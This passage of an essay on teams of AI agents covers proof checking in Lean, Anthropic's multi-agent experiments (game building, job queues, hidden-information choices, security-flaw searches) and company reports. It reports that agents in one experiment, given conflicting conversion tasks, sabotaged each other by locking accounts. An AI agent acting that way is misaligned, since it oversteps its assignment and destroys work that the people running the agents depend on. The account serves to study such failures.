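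El Kandoussi's first guideline recommends mixing models from different developers, but neither proof team did so. An error that all the copies make matters less when a checker rejects every wrong proof, because it can delay the work but can't get into the result.

### What office work lacks

A proof checker is close to a perfect selector. If each attempt at a lemma has a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding, 60 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, and Lean will identify it. Voting can't do this, because it works only when the right answer is more common than any wrong one. With a checker, the team's actual score equals its oracle score, and more attempts can only help.

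A checker also makes division of labour safer. Once Lean accepts a proof, other agents can build on the statement without reading the proof or trusting whoever wrote it. Their later work doesn't make the accepted theorem false, whereas a change to one part of an ordinary program can break another part that used to work.

Lean can't check whether a statement means what people intended. For Fermat's theorem, this leaves people very little to check, because the goal fits on one line and a separate program confirmed that it matches the version in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs. A badly worded milestone would at worst be useless, because the final proof still has to establish the one-line goal.

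Most office tasks have no equivalent of that line. No program can check whether a market analysis is sound or a project plan realistic. The delivery-date program is partly checkable. The designer can run it on hundreds of orders, but tests cover only the dates somebody thought to include, and if a test is based on the wrong calendar, an incorrect program will pass it. It is worth having a person confirm the list of closing days before the agents start, for the same reason that the proof team checked statements before proving them.

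### Large teams without a proof checker

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of Claude agents doing less orderly work. In one experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents shared a forum and code repository. All the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, and their interfaces were incomprehensible.

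Much of the older models' work never reached the game. Teams of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code), respectively, but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

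The researchers also varied the prompt. One version told the agents to form teams, another prescribed the kinds of team, and a third put a chief executive agent in charge. These changes made little difference, so the Fermat run probably didn't succeed because it had one lead agent. It more likely succeeded because the proof came in pieces with fixed statements and an exact test for each, while the parts of a game keep changing and no program can test whether the game is fun.

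Copies of one model also tended to do the same thing at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another test, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They sent requests up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Automatic retries can therefore turn a small fault into a larger one when every agent follows the same rule.

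A group of agents could fail to use information that a single agent would have used. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. Every agent received a common set of facts that favoured the wrong option, while the decisive facts were divided among individual members. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models only 17% to 36%.

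Three agents each had orders to convert the same program to a different language, and none knew about the others. Agents on every model tested assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging the others' work, for instance by locking their accounts. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A designer can avoid this conflict by giving one agent or person the right to decide the goal.

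The most favourable result came from a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. A team of 45 Mythos Preview agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

The team found about ten flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about three, but roughly half of the flaws the team found were in parts of the code that the independent agents had not been told to search. Excluding those, the team found about five per million tokens, which Anthropic regards as comparable. The team missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so running both would have found more than either alone. The work also divides easily, since an agent that overlooks one flaw doesn't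 stop another agent from finding the next.

### Reports from companies

Most accounts of agent teams at work come from companies that sell or use the models. These accounts are better evidence of what people have built than of how often those systems fail.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a stress test at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Over nearly 2,000 sessions costing $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor. As with the proof, the goal had a clear test, but a compiler that builds Linux may still mishandle other programs.

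Published figures on everyday work mostly describe volume. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, an interview with two members of the team behind Anthropic's coding tool, Willison (2026) reports that an agent called Claude Tag now lands 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests. The figure doesn't measure how much correction the changes needed, or whether several agents working together did better than one.

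Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* covers Rakuten, a Japanese company that has introduced agents across its business functions. Yusuke Kaji, Rakuten's general manager of AI for business, has been able to hand over larger jobs to successive models. But agents in separate departments don't necessarily work as a team.

Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes agents that share the maintenance of a codebase, including sorting feedback, planning, writing and reviewing code, and reporting progress. Each agent has a clear task and its own schedule. One engineering team wrote rosters of what each person and agent does because this made the work easier to direct. People set the goals and review the output, so they do part of the checking that Lean did for the proof, but only as fast as they can read.
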